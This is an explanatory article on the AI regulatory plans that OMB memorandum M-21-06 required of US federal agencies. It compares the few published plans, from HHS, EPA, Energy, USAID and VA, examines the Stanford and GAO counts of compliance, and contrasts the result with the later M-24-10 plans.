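# The AI regulatory plans that OMB memorandum M-21-06 required of US agencies, and why few were filed

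## What the memorandum required, and of whom

In November 2020 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding instructions to federal agencies, sent US agencies memorandum M-21-06, which told them how to regulate private uses of artificial intelligence. Most of the memorandum is advice on making rules or using alternatives to them. Near the end, it required certain agencies to review their legal powers over AI applications, set out the results on a template and send them to OMB by 17 May 2021. Few agencies published the resulting documents, called Agency AI Plans, partly because the memorandum did not make clear which agencies had to submit one.

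### Orders, memoranda and their force

OMB prepares the president's budget and checks that agencies carry out the president's policies. One of its branches, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), reviews significant draft rules from most agencies before they are issued. OMB told agencies to send their AI plans to OIRA.

The duty to write those plans began with the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019), usually known as the AI Leadership Order. An executive order is a written direction from the president to the executive branch. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), a Stanford study of how far agencies had carried out federal AI mandates, treats such orders as having the force of law. That is fair within the executive branch, because an agency head who ignores one is disobeying the president. But the AI Leadership Order ends with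 a standard clause under which nobody gains a right to enforce it in court, so a company or citizen could not sue under it to obtain a missing plan. The order also provided no funding of its own.

An OMB memorandum ranks below an executive order. In it, the OMB director fills in the details of what the president has ordered. Agencies comply because the president backs the instruction and because OMB reviews their budgets and rules. Neither the executive order behind M-21-06 nor the memorandum itself sets a penalty for failing to file a plan.

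### From the order to the deadline

President Donald Trump signed the AI Leadership Order on 11 February 2019. It launched the American AI Initiative, and most of its text concerns research funding, federal data, computing and training. Regulation has section 6 to itself, where the White House laid down a chain of duties:

1. Within 180 days of the order, OMB issues a memorandum to the heads of all agencies on regulatory and non-regulatory approaches to AI, and on ways to reduce barriers to its use.
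2. Before making the memorandum final, OMB puts out a draft for public comment.
3. Within 180 days of the memorandum, the heads of "implementing agencies that also have regulatory authorities" review their authorities relevant to AI and submit to OMB plans "to achieve consistency with the memorandum".

The first 180-day period ended on 10 August 2019. OMB released its draft about five months later, on 7 January 2020 according to Broccolo's *US Office of Management and Budget Issues a Memorandum*. OMB's *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020) appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 13 January. The comment period closed on 13 March, according to *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines the executive branch for Congress. OMB issued the final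 memorandum eight months later, on 17 November 2020. Lawrence and colleagues put the delay at about 16 months, but from 10 August 2019 to 17 November 2020 is 465 days, or 15 months and a week.

The delay also pushed back the due date for the agencies' plans. Had OMB met its own deadline, the plans would have been due in early February 2020, with almost a year of Trump's term left. Because the agencies' deadline was counted from the final memorandum, it fell in May 2021, four months into Joe Biden's presidency. (The 180th day was a Sunday, and OMB set the deadline for the Monday.) *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition*, a note from the law firm Wiley, promptly pointed out that the timetable pushed agency planning into a new administration. Russell Vought, the OMB director who signed the memorandum, had left office by the time the plans were due.

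### What OMB wanted from regulators

M-21-06, OMB's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), concerns AI that companies and others outside the federal government develop and deploy. It expressly excludes the government's own use of AI. It focuses on "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn to do specific tasks. The January 2020 draft also excluded "strong" or "general" AI as more theoretical, but the final version omits that statement.

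OMB told agencies to avoid actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth", and to consider new regulation only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary. Agencies were to compare the risks of an AI application with the risks people would face without it. If the application lowered those risks, the rules should presumably permit it. Agencies could sometimes use their powers against inconsistent or burdensome state laws. OMB also recommended alternatives to rulemaking, including guidance, pilot programmes with waivers, and voluntary technical standards.

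The memorandum sets out ten principles that serve as something like a checklist. Public participation, scientific integrity and information quality, and interagency coordination concern how an agency makes a rule. Risk assessment and management, benefits and costs, and flexibility concern how it evaluates a rule. Under flexibility, OMB preferred performance goals to technical specifications because it expected advances in AI to make the specifications outdated. The remaining four principles are public trust, fairness and non-discrimination, disclosure and transparency, and safety and security.

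*New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, a commentary from the think tank Brookings, called the memorandum's scope reasonable and its text nuanced, but cited "real causes for concern" about its long-term effect on AI regulation. The tilt it objected to also appears in the requirements for the plans, which had to report obstacles to AI as well as agencies' powers to regulate it.

### The template, field by field

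Appendix B of the memorandum is a blank form with five headings. The body covers the same topics in slightly different words, and its instructions are stronger for some topics than for others.

| Field | What the agency lists | Wording in the body |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Statutory authorities | Statutes that direct or authorise it to issue regulations specifically on the development and use of AI applications | "must" |
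| 2. Active collections of AI-related information | Information it collects on private-sector AI, with any legal limits on using or sharing that information | "must" for the collections, "should" for the limits |
| 3. AI use case priorities | AI applications within its regulatory authorities | "must" |
| 4. AI regulatory barriers | Existing processes, policies or regulations that inhibit the development or commercialisation of AI | "must" |
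| 5. Planned regulatory actions | Actions it plans or is considering, with its use of the memorandum's principles where possible | "requests" |

The word "specifically" in the first field causes a problem because most federal power over AI comes from general laws that Congress passed for other purposes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, sets safety standards for motor vehicles, including those with self-driving software, under a general vehicle-safety statute. Read literally, the first field excludes that statute, even though self-driving software plainly belongs in the third field as an application within the agency's authority. An agency inclined to say little could use the literal reading to list no statutes.

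The second field covers information collections that OMB has approved under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires agencies to get OMB's permission before asking ten or more people or firms the same questions. Each approved collection has a control number, which goes in the template. OMB therefore already had the full list of collections and needed agencies to identify the ones that dealt with AI. The legal limits also go in this field. OMB's examples were restrictions on confidential business information, personally identifiable information, protected health information, law enforcement information and classified material.

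Fields three and four probably took the most work. Agencies had to base their answers on "stakeholder engagement", so an agency that took the instruction seriously had to ask companies and other outsiders which AI applications mattered most and which existing rules hindered them. OMB prescribed no procedure for this and gave agencies six months.

OMB required agencies to complete the plan's first four fields but only requested the fifth, which covers the AI rules an agency is preparing. The form does not show this difference, because all five headings carry the same instruction to "list and describe".

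The template has no option for an agency with nothing to report. A month later, Congress passed the AI in Government Act of 2020, which concerns agencies' own use of AI. It lets an agency post either a plan or, as GAO summarises it, a written determination that the agency does not use AI and does not expect to. M-21-06 has no equivalent, so an outsider who finds no plan on an agency's website cannot tell whether the agency ignored the duty or never had it.

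A missing plan is also hard to interpret because the AI Leadership Order required agencies only to submit their plans to OMB. OMB's memorandum added a publication requirement, telling agencies to email the plan to OIRA and to post it on, or link to it from, the guidance page of their websites. An agency that emailed its plan without posting it would have complied with the order but not the memorandum, and anyone counting plans from outside would have marked it as missing. Neither document required OMB to publish the plans it received.

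### Plans and inventories

The heading "AI use case priorities" is easy to confuse with the AI use case inventory, a separate document required by Executive Order 13960. Trump signed that order on 3 December 2020, sixteen days after OMB issued M-21-06, and it required agencies to list their own uses of AI. A carmaker's use of AI in its vehicles belongs in the Transportation Department's Agency AI Plan, while the department's use of AI to sort its own records belongs in its inventory.

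Agencies have to prepare inventories every year, and Congress made this a statutory duty in the defence authorisation act for 2023, as Lawrence and colleagues report. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* describes the Biden administration as continuing the efforts that the 2020 order began. OMB, by contrast, set one deadline for the Agency AI Plans and no schedule for updating them.

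### Two tests and no list

An agency owed a plan if it was an implementing agency and had regulatory authorities. Both conditions are harder to apply than they look.

Section 3 of the AI Leadership Order describes implementing agencies as those that conduct foundational AI research, develop and deploy AI applications, provide educational grants, "and regulate and provide guidance for applications of AI technologies". Doing one of these things is almost certainly enough to qualify, although the "and", read literally, means an agency must do all of them. Hardly any agency does all of them, and the order elsewhere gives separate duties to implementing agencies "that also" fund research or "that also" provide educational grants. Those phrases would be pointless if every implementing agency did both.

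An agency could not tell from the order's description whether it was covered, because the section ends with the words "as determined by the co-chairs of the NSTC Select Committee". The co-chairs of the Select Committee on AI, a White House body that coordinates federal AI work, were to decide, and the order did not require them to publish their decision or tell the agencies concerned. OMB had 21 months between the order and the final memorandum to obtain a list and attach it. Instead, it repeated the phrase "implementing agencies with regulatory authorities", named no agencies and left out even the order's definition. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) later told GAO that 14 of the 23 agencies in GAO's audit had been designated, but OSTP had never announced this.

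The other condition, having regulatory authority, could mean any power to make or enforce rules on private parties, or only a power that reaches their AI applications. The order's wording favours the broad reading. It requires agencies that have regulatory authorities to "review their authorities relevant to applications of AI", and an agency would discover whether it has any such authorities through that review. On this reading, an implementing agency with ordinary rulemaking powers but none over AI still owed a plan, though a very short one. Many agencies later took the narrow view and told GAO that the requirement did not apply to them. The text supports Lawrence and colleagues' view that neither condition is "self-defining or obvious".

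Congress gave independent regulatory agencies, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, some autonomy from the president, and in 2020 OIRA did not review their draft rules. OMB addressed M-21-06 to all executive branch departments and agencies, "including independent regulatory agencies", so the ten principles were meant for them too. It is less clear whether they owed plans, because only implementing agencies did, and the AI Leadership Order does not mention independent regulators. Executive Order 13960, by contrast, exempts them from the inventories. The memorandum's addressees were easy to confuse with the agencies that owed plans. Broccolo, writing for a legal audience, described the draft as going to all "implementing agencies", but OMB had addressed it to the heads of executive departments and agencies generally.

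Even without a list, some agencies could tell that they had to file a plan. The Department of Health and Human Services, for example, has regulatory authority on either reading because it includes the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices that run on AI. The department also fits the description of an implementing agency, and the order names it among the agencies that must give AI work priority on their high-performance computers.

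It is harder to tell whether the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to file a plan. It has wide powers over pollution, so it meets the second condition on the broad reading. On the narrow reading, it meets the condition only if a rule about monitoring emissions counts as an authority over AI when a factory uses machine-learning software to do the monitoring. Whether EPA meets the first condition is even less clear. It is not among the 14 agencies that OSTP later named to GAO, which suggests that it did not have to file, but EPA had no list to consult in May 2021 and filed a plan anyway.

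## What the published plans said: HHS and four others

By November 2022, five agencies had posted a plan on OMB's template: the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), EPA, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the Department of Energy, and the Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most US foreign aid. HHS wrote by far the fullest plan, while EPA, Energy and USAID each answered that they had no statute to list. The plans differ partly because HHS regulates far more AI than USAID ever did, and partly because the agencies interpreted the question differently.

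Lawrence and colleagues counted the entries in HHS's plan. The table shows their totals beside the answers in the plans from EPA (2021), USAID and the Department of Energy (2021).

| Field | HHS | EPA | USAID | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory authorities | 11 statutes | No "explicit statutory authority" | No statute that lets it regulate AI | "None" |
| Information collections | More than 32 | None approved or requested | None | "None" |
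| AI use case priorities | 12 | None identified outside the federal government | Not aware of any | "None" |
| Regulatory barriers | 10 | None identified | Not aware of any | "None" |
| Planned regulatory actions | 4 | None | None at present | "None" |

HHS seems to have disregarded the word "specifically" in the form's first field, because Lawrence and colleagues describe its 11 statutes as authorising it "directly or indirectly" to regulate AI applications. EPA followed the wording literally and answered that it has no *explicit* authority, which leaves open whether it has any other kind.

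### How a law that never mentions AI can cover it

Medical-device law shows why the indirect statutes matter. HHS's Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which defines a device by what its maker intends it to do. An article on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, credits this for the definition's long life. Software that looks for tumours in scans is a device because its maker sells it for diagnosis, whether programmers wrote its rules by hand or it learned them from examples. However, Congress amended the definition in 2016 because the growing role of software in health care had made it ambiguous. The amendment removed some programs, such as hospital administration software, from FDA's authority.

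In its first AI strategy, published in January 2021, HHS said its regulatory responsibilities cover standards for health care delivery, payments, medical device software, medical products and food, and privacy. Congress granted most of these powers without AI in mind, but they can still apply to it. For instance, the privacy rules restrict when a hospital may give patient records to a company that wants to train a model on them. Payment rules affect whether a hospital can recover the cost of an AI tool from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

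Device law also creates the sort of obstacle that OMB wanted agencies to report in the form's fourth field. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. FDA generally requires another submission if the maker needs to change a device already on sale. For the riskiest devices, this is a supplement to the original approval. For most others, it is a new "510(k)", a filing in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

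That process suits a hip implant better than it suits machine-learning software. A company that sells a program for flagging possible pneumonia on chest X-rays might want to retrain it every few months on images from more hospitals. Each retraining could improve the program but could also require another filing and another wait, so the company may well leave the older, less accurate version in place.

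FDA proposed a way around this in a discussion paper of April 2019. A company would submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device, made up of two documents. In the first, the company would state what it intends to change through learning (in the X-ray example, accuracy on images from new types of scanner). In the second, it would describe which data it will use, how it will test the retrained program, and what result the program must reach before release. If FDA accepted both, the company could make those changes without a new submission, and would go back to FDA only for changes outside the plan.

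### What became of FDA's plans

FDA published an action plan for AI-based device software on 12 January 2021, four months before the Agency AI Plans were due. The plan had five parts, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Issues Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Action Plan*, and the first included draft guidance on change control plans, which FDA intended to publish that year. These five parts are FDA's own list, which is different from the list of four planned actions that HHS gave OMB. But the change control guidance was a public promise about regulating AI, with a date attached, and it was still current when HHS's plan fell due, so its outcome can be checked.

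FDA missed the date. Before it published the draft guidance, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022, which authorised makers to include change control plans in their submissions, according to the Congressional Research Service. FDA published the draft in April 2023 and the final version in December 2024. The 2019 proposal had therefore taken more than five years to become final guidance, with the help of a new statute. OMB had set no date for updating the Agency AI Plans, so HHS never had to report such delays in one.

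In December 2025 HHS (2025) asked for public comment on how it could use regulation, reimbursement and research funding to speed the adoption of AI in clinical care. It particularly wanted to hear from AI developers, providers and those facing barriers, and it received nearly 500 submissions by the deadline of 23 February 2026, according to JD Supra's *HHS Asks the Public*. OMB had asked HHS a similar question five years earlier, in the fourth field of its plan, and HHS listed ten barriers.

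More device policy may follow. GovCIO Media & Research's *HHS Identifies Three Priorities for Clinical AI Adoption* quotes an official who promised that FDA would release ideas on "advanced clinical AI tools" for comment "in very short order". The same outlet reports five final HHS rules on health information technology, which cover AI transparency among other subjects.

None of this updates the 2021 plan. HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB M-25-21* (2025) has a confusingly similar name, but it responds to a later OMB memorandum about the department's own use of AI.

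### Why HHS had answers ready

Lawrence and colleagues call HHS's plan "exemplary" and attribute its depth to earlier work at HHS. They point to the department's AI strategy, a manual called the Trustworthy AI Playbook, and FDA's action plan for devices.

The strategy plausibly explains why HHS filed a plan. HHS began developing it in 2019, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *HHS Establishes 'AI Ambition' in New Strategy*, and released the seven-page document after naming a chief AI officer, Oki Mek, who was to lead a new AI Council. HHS therefore had someone to give OMB's request to when it arrived. The strategy also lists "regulating and overseeing the use of AI in the health industry" among the department's key missions, so its staff had already thought of HHS as a regulator of AI as well as a user of it. The Playbook is a weaker explanation because HHS dated it September 2021, four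 months after the plans were due.

FDA's contribution was probably the most useful. The "stakeholder engagement" that OMB required is hard to organise from nothing in six months, and FDA had been doing it for two years. When FDA announced its action plan, it called the plan a direct response to feedback on the 2019 discussion paper. HHS could draw on comments from device makers about which rules got in their way, while an agency new to the subject would have had to ask for them.

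Preparation can't fully explain how much HHS reported, though. HHS oversees an industry that was already selling AI products under its rules, so it would have had a fair amount to report even without a strategy. Preparation made that material easier to find and put on a form.

### EPA: a long answer with no authority in it

Lawrence and colleagues group EPA with HHS and VA as the agencies that gave more detail, but nearly all of EPA's detail is about matters other than regulation. EPA named no statute, information collection, barrier or planned rule. Under AI use cases, it wrote that it had identified no application outside the federal government within its regulatory authority, then added three paragraphs about research and outreach.

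Those paragraphs describe grants for projects that use machine learning, and groups run by EPA's computational toxicology centre, with hundreds of participants from more than 50 organisations. A National Academies committee was to advise on technologies that might matter to EPA's research over the next 10 to 20 years. EPA also reported a 2020 webinar on using predictive analytics to choose which sites to inspect. One of the two speakers was from Stanford's RegLab, whose director, Daniel Ho, later co-wrote the study that counted the plans. OMB had asked about private parties' AI, but these paragraphs describe how EPA itself studies and uses AI.

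EPA seems to have overlooked that distinction. Its web page *Summary of Executive Order 13859* introduces the response as information about its plan "for use of artificial intelligence applications". In the field for planned regulatory actions, EPA wrote that it had begun work on AI strategies, starting with technical architecture and internal governance. It listed all ten of OMB's principles and promised that they would guide it, but did not connect any of them to a rule.

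One example in the plan suggests an application that EPA might have listed. EPA expressed particular interest in using AI to mimic human behaviour that affects people's exposure to chemicals, and it placed this in "the regulation of chemicals and pesticides". A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States generally has to register it with EPA and supply evidence about its risks. If the company estimated exposure with a machine-learning model, EPA would have to decide whether to accept the estimate, and would then be setting terms for a private use of AI under a pesticide law that need not mention AI. An agency following HHS's approach would have put that law in the first field and the exposure model in the third.

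EPA at least recorded its reasoning. It said that it was looking for explicit authority and would keep talking to outside groups to identify barriers. A critic can dispute the choice to look for explicit authority, and can ask later whether the talks continued and what barriers they identified.

### Veterans Affairs: a provider more than a regulator

VA posted its plan on its *VA Guidance Documents* page, as OMB had instructed. The plan appears there beside the department's AI strategy and AI use case inventory.

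The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) wrote its strategy in response to the AI Leadership Order, after what it called a comprehensive review of its existing AI efforts and opportunities. The strategy's goals concern developing and implementing AI within VA, which is how the department understood its part in the order. This suits a department that mainly runs hospitals and pays benefits. A program that helps a VA doctor read a scan is the government's own AI, so it belongs in the inventory even if a private company built it.

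VA has some authority over private parties. For example, it guarantees home loans that private lenders make to veterans, and it sets conditions on how those lenders judge borrowers. M-21-06 would cover a lender's automated underwriting software but not the hospital program, which is the department's own. So the amount of detail in a VA document is a poor guide to how much regulatory authority the department has, as it is with EPA.

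### Is "None" a truthful answer?

USAID and Energy published the shortest plans. Lawrence and colleagues credit USAID with a commitment to transparency for publishing one at all, but they cite Energy's as a reason to doubt that every agency made a meaningful attempt to identify its authorities.

USAID answered each field with a full sentence in a file dated 12 May 2021, five days before the deadline. It wrote, for example, that no statute directs or authorises it to regulate AI and that it has collected no information on private-sector AI. These answers are credible and unsurprising, because USAID spent money abroad through grants and contracts and had little to do with regulating American companies. The wording is loose only in the fields that called for stakeholder engagement, where USAID wrote that it was "not aware" of any use cases or barriers, which it could have written without asking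 any stakeholders.

The Department of Energy entered "None" five times and nothing else. Its August 2021 web page, *M-21-06* (2021), adds that the department "has no information in response" to the memorandum. That is an odd way to report a legal review, because a finding that the department's statutes gave it no power over AI would itself have been information.

Even so, the first "None" is probably correct given the form's wording. Energy did have a statute about AI by then, in the defence authorisation act that became law on 1 January 2021. The text in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021) directs the energy secretary to review the department's policies for managing risk in AI projects. It also requires a report to Congress on whether applicants for certain research funding should have to supply an ethics or risk statement. These provisions cover the department's own policies and the research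 it funds, and give it no power to write rules for AI that a private company develops with its own money.

On the same reading, the Federal Trade Commission could also have written "None", even though it can use a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices to act against a company that makes false claims about an AI product. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Current Regulatory Landscape of AI in Public Health & Health Care* (2023) describes the commission's role in health care AI as integral.

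The third field is a better test of Energy's plan, because it covers AI applications within an agency's regulatory authorities and does not require a statute about AI. Energy sets minimum efficiency standards for household appliances, and an air conditioner whose software learns when to run has to meet them like any other. This connection is much weaker than the one between car safety and self-driving software, and a careful lawyer might consider it and still write "None". But one sentence of explanation would have shown that somebody had considered it.

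The Department of Energy also had people who understood AI, since its national laboratories do AI research. But those researchers don't write appliance standards, and the offices that do may never have seen OMB's form. The department's answer of "None" in the first field was probably defensible, but it probably did not try very hard on the other four.

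## The Stanford count of 2022

The figure of five published plans comes from *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, a white paper from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho released it on 20 December 2022, nineteen months after the plans were due, and a peer-reviewed version followed in August 2023. They judged that 41 agencies were probably required to produce a plan and found that 36 of them, or 88 percent, had published none. The count of 41 is less certain than the count of five, because the White House never told them which agencies the requirement covered.

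### Choosing 41 agencies

Lawrence and colleagues first looked online for the list of implementing agencies that the co-chairs of the Select Committee on AI were supposed to have settled. They found none, asked a member of the committee, and got no answer on which agencies it included. So they made their own list:

- 21 Cabinet-level bodies, meaning the 15 executive departments and six others, such as EPA and the Small Business Administration
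- 19 independent regulatory agencies that a federal statute lists by name, such as the Federal Trade Commission
- USAID, because it had a seat on the National Security Council

The authors warned that this list might include too many agencies or too few, and it probably has both problems. It includes OMB, which was the recipient of the plans. It leaves out the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, although the authors cite that agency's work on job discrimination as an example of existing regulation that reaches AI. USAID supplied one of the five plans, but it is an odd addition because its seat on the National Security Council has little to do with regulation.

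The 19 independent regulators affect the percentage most. None published a plan, and it is unclear whether the AI Leadership Order required them to. Without them, 17 of the remaining 22 agencies (77 percent) published nothing. That is still a poor record, so the main finding doesn't depend on whether the order covered the independent regulators. GAO later used a different list of agencies and reached a different count.

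### Searching as a member of the public would

The Stanford researchers looked for each agency's plan in four ways. They checked the guidance page where OMB had told agencies to post their plans, searched Google, used the agency's own search box, and looked through the publications library on AI.gov, the website of the National AI Initiative. They counted a plan if they found it in any of these ways by 23 November 2022.

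A document had to follow OMB's template to count. The Department of Homeland Security, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had published AI strategies, but the authors excluded them because they gave much less detail about regulation than OMB wanted. That seems right, since an agency can write a long AI strategy without mentioning any rule it enforces on companies.

The Stanford paper describes four absences as notable: the Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Homeland Security, and Housing and Urban Development. Transportation's is the hardest to excuse. The department contains the Federal Aviation Administration and the agency that sets safety standards for cars, so its staff almost certainly knew that some of the AI they regulate belongs to private companies.

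Even the count of five overstates what the public learned, because only HHS listed any statutes that authorise it to regulate AI.

### Twelve requirements out of 45

The plans were one part of a larger study. Lawrence and colleagues went through the AI Leadership Order, Executive Order 13960 and the AI in Government Act line by line, identified 45 requirements for federal bodies, and looked for public evidence that each had been carried out. They could verify that fewer than 40 percent had been.

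That is true, but the real figure is a good deal lower, and the breakdown behind it contains a slip. The authors report 11 requirements implemented, 7 not implemented and 26 unknown, which add up to 44. They also give 11 of 45 as 27 percent, when it is 24 percent. The appendix to the 2023 version resolves both problems, because its entries for the three laws add up to 12 implemented requirements:

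| Law | Implemented | Not implemented | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leadership Order | 9 | 1 | 13 | 23 |
| Executive Order 13960 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| AI in Government Act | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| All three | 12 | 7 | 26 | 45 |

Twelve of 45 is 27 percent, so the percentage was right and the 11 was wrong. The summary table in the 2023 version also swaps the "implemented" and "not implemented" headings. A reader who saw only that table would think the government had carried out two-thirds of the AI in Government Act, when it had verifiably carried out one of six requirements.

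The scoring was fairly generous. Late documents still counted as implemented, so OMB got credit for M-21-06 even though it issued the memo 15 months late. The researchers also gave agencies the benefit of the doubt when the evidence was ambiguous. Outsiders can't call many of the 26 unknowns failures, because nobody had to report publicly on those requirements. One example is the requirement that agencies take part in interagency bodies on trustworthy AI.

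In the Stanford count, the Agency AI Plans are the only one of the AI Leadership Order's 23 requirements scored as not implemented. The government did meet other requirements with deadlines, such as OMB's memorandum and a Commerce Department plan for technical standards. The order assigned each of those to a named body, while the duty to write AI plans fell on a class of agencies that nobody had named.

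The authors also found that 23 of 49 agencies and sub-agencies already known to use AI had published no AI use case inventory.

### Was it a lack of capacity?

Stanford HAI attributed the results to "a leadership vacuum and capacity gap". The 2023 version adds a shortage of resources and argues that vague instructions made these problems worse. An agency without technical experts will struggle to work out which of its statutes apply to AI, and without a senior official behind the task, its staff will prioritize other work. The authors cite an estimate that less than 2 percent of new machine-learning PhDs went into government in 2020, compared with 60 percent into industry.

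This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the authors did not measure staff, budgets or expertise at the 41 agencies. They inferred a lack of capacity mostly from the low count, and they say that they can't rule out other explanations. Some of their data supports the hypothesis. HHS had done the most preparation and wrote the best plan. Large parent agencies also did better on the inventories. Of the 37 large ones, 16 had published an inventory, compared with 17 of all 78 parent agencies.

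A lack of experts would explain thin plans much better than missing ones. The Defense, Treasury and Justice Departments published no plan, while the much smaller USAID did. The Department of Energy gave one-word answers, which any agency could have written in an afternoon. The State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had people who could write strategies that dealt with AI, but they still didn't fill in OMB's form.

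Weak leadership is a more convincing explanation for the missing plans. After the white paper came out, at least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation for not having one. All but one of the late publishers the authors knew of are subject to the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990, which gave OMB more authority over the finances of 24 major agencies. The authors take this as a sign that White House attention matters. Congress also required the inventories by law in the same month as the white paper, so it is hard to know what prompted the agencies. Either way, they responded within months, which is not long enough to recruit many AI experts. The authors mention no agency that responded by posting an Agency AI Plan.

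The Stanford paper also considers whether agencies take less notice of a president who is about to leave. That could help explain the missing plans, because OMB issued M-21-06 two weeks after Trump lost the 2020 election, but agencies did somewhat better on the inventories required by Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed even later. One difference is that the Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together agencies' technology heads, issued instructions for the inventories and set a new deadline in autumn 2021, under Biden. The paper reports no similar follow-up for the plans.

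Vague instructions probably deserve more of the blame for the missing plans than the three Stanford researchers gave them. The researchers could not determine which agencies were covered, even after asking the committee in charge. A lawyer at a small commission had the same documents and much less reason to persist. The researchers' first recommendation is that future mandates name the agencies and sub-agencies that must comply, define the AI that is covered, and explain how to interpret silence.

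### What a public search can miss

Lawrence and colleagues used only public sources, so they would have missed any plan that an agency emailed to OMB without posting. They reply that missed deadlines are serious in such a fast-moving field, and that the difficulty of finding the documents is "itself telling". That difficulty is evidence that agencies did not post their plans, but a web search cannot establish the paper's claim that 88 percent of them "failed" to submit plans.

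Agencies may also miss deadlines just as often on subjects other than AI. The authors concede this possibility and note that few comparable studies exist, but answer that the failures matter anyway because AI is so consequential. That is a reasonable defence of the count, but the objection is a more serious problem for their explanation of the failures. If agencies neglect White House paperwork at a similar rate on every subject, a shortage of AI expertise can't be the main reason.

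Another objection is that the study gives all 45 requirements equal weight, although some matter far more than others. The study acknowledges this, and its full tracker is public so that readers can apply their own weights. It also notes that important items were among those left undone, including an estimate of the federal AI workforce gap and guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI. The 88 percent figure has a similar problem, because it counts the Federal Maritime Commission as much as the Department of Transportation.

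### A better result in 2024

OMB asked agencies for AI plans again in March 2024, and this time most large agencies published them. The new memorandum, M-24-10, covered agencies' own use of AI and gave each agency until late September 2024 to post either a compliance plan or a written determination that it did not use, and did not expect to use, AI covered by the memorandum. Agencies were to update the plans every two years until 2036, but OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 in 2025, before the first update was due.

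Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, another Stanford study co-written by Ho, checked the results as of 20 October 2024. They found that 30 of 35 large agencies, or 86 percent, had posted a plan or a determination, and compared this with the 12 percent that had published Agency AI Plans. (They give the earlier result as 5 of 40 agencies, where the original has 5 of 41.)

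Those percentages are for quite different groups of agencies. The 35 are the 24 agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act and 11 other independent agencies with at least 1,000 employees, while almost half of the 41 were independent regulators. Comparing only the agencies under the act is fairer. Nineteen of them were on the 2022 list, and five of those 19, or 26 percent, had published an Agency AI Plan. Under M-24-10 all 24 published, 19 by the deadline and the rest within weeks. The improvement is smaller on this comparison, but still very large.

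Clearer coverage probably explains part of it. M-24-10 applied to each agency without waiting for a White House committee to decide who was included, and an agency with nothing to report could say so. Of the 55 agencies that responded, 42 filed plans, which suggests that the other 13 said they had nothing to report. Clear coverage also helped outsiders follow up on missing plans. For FedScoop's *U.S. agencies publish plans to comply with White House AI memo*, a reporter found 22 plans just after the deadline, then contacted the agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act whose plans she couldn't find. The Justice and Education Departments, the Social Security Administration and the Small Business Administration all replied that theirs would be online soon.

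Both M-21-06 and M-24-10 came with a template, so the template explains very little of why agencies did better under M-24-10. Posting instructions don't explain it either, because M-21-06 specified a web address and M-24-10 did not. As a result, the 2024 plans ended up on inventory pages, policy pages and the pages of agencies' technology offices.

A more important change may have been that each agency had someone responsible for the work, because M-24-10 required agencies to appoint a chief AI officer four months before the plans were due. Wang and colleagues found that 89 percent of the publicly named officers already held another post, such as chief information officer. About 65 percent of agencies made no specific request for AI funding in their 2025 budgets, and 28 of the 42 plans reported barriers to using AI responsibly, with shortages of money and expertise among the most common.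 These agencies published plans despite the kinds of shortage that Lawrence and colleagues had blamed in 2022.

The comparison is still loose. The plans M-24-10 required were easier to write, since an agency can describe its own committees and procedures without working out which of its statutes apply to a company's software. ChatGPT had also been released in the meantime, and by 2024 few senior officials needed persuading that AI was worth their time.

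Clear coverage did not ensure that smaller agencies filed, either. Only six of the 11 large independent agencies published a plan or a determination. Outside the group of 35, just 25 of the other 231 agencies that Wang and colleagues examined (11 percent) did so, close to the rate for the Agency AI Plans. Some of those 231 may belong to larger bodies that filed on their behalf. The agencies with a perfect record were those over which OMB has the most financial authority, which again suggests that pressure from the White House mattered at least as much as clear instructions.

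## The GAO audit and what followed

In December 2023, a year after the Stanford white paper, GAO published its own count. GAO could see more than the Stanford researchers because agencies gave its auditors documents whether or not they had posted them. It also used a narrower test, counting only implementing agencies that reported having regulatory authority over AI applications, and found six among 23 large civilian agencies. As of September 2023, HHS and the Justice Department had plans, while the Departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security, the Interior and Transportation did not.

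The Justice Department's plan is a surprise, because Lawrence and colleagues had found none in November 2022. GAO did not report whether the department wrote the plan in the following ten months or already had one that outsiders couldn't find.

These agencies did much better on other AI requirements. All 20 agencies required to prepare an inventory of AI use cases had done so, although GAO found gaps or errors in 15 of the inventories. All 23 agencies had named an official responsible for AI.

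### Why four departments had no plan

Agriculture told GAO that its AI work was largely internal and in a research setting. That might explain a short AI use case inventory, but M-21-06 covered AI outside the government, and the department regulates many companies. For example, it inspects slaughterhouses, so a meatpacker that wanted to use software to check carcasses for disease would have to follow the department's rules. Agriculture seems to have made the same mistake as EPA, which filled its plan with its own research.

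Interior said it lacked resources. Of the four explanations, this one best fits the Stanford researchers' view that agencies lacked capacity, because a serious review of Interior's statutes would have taken lawyers' time.

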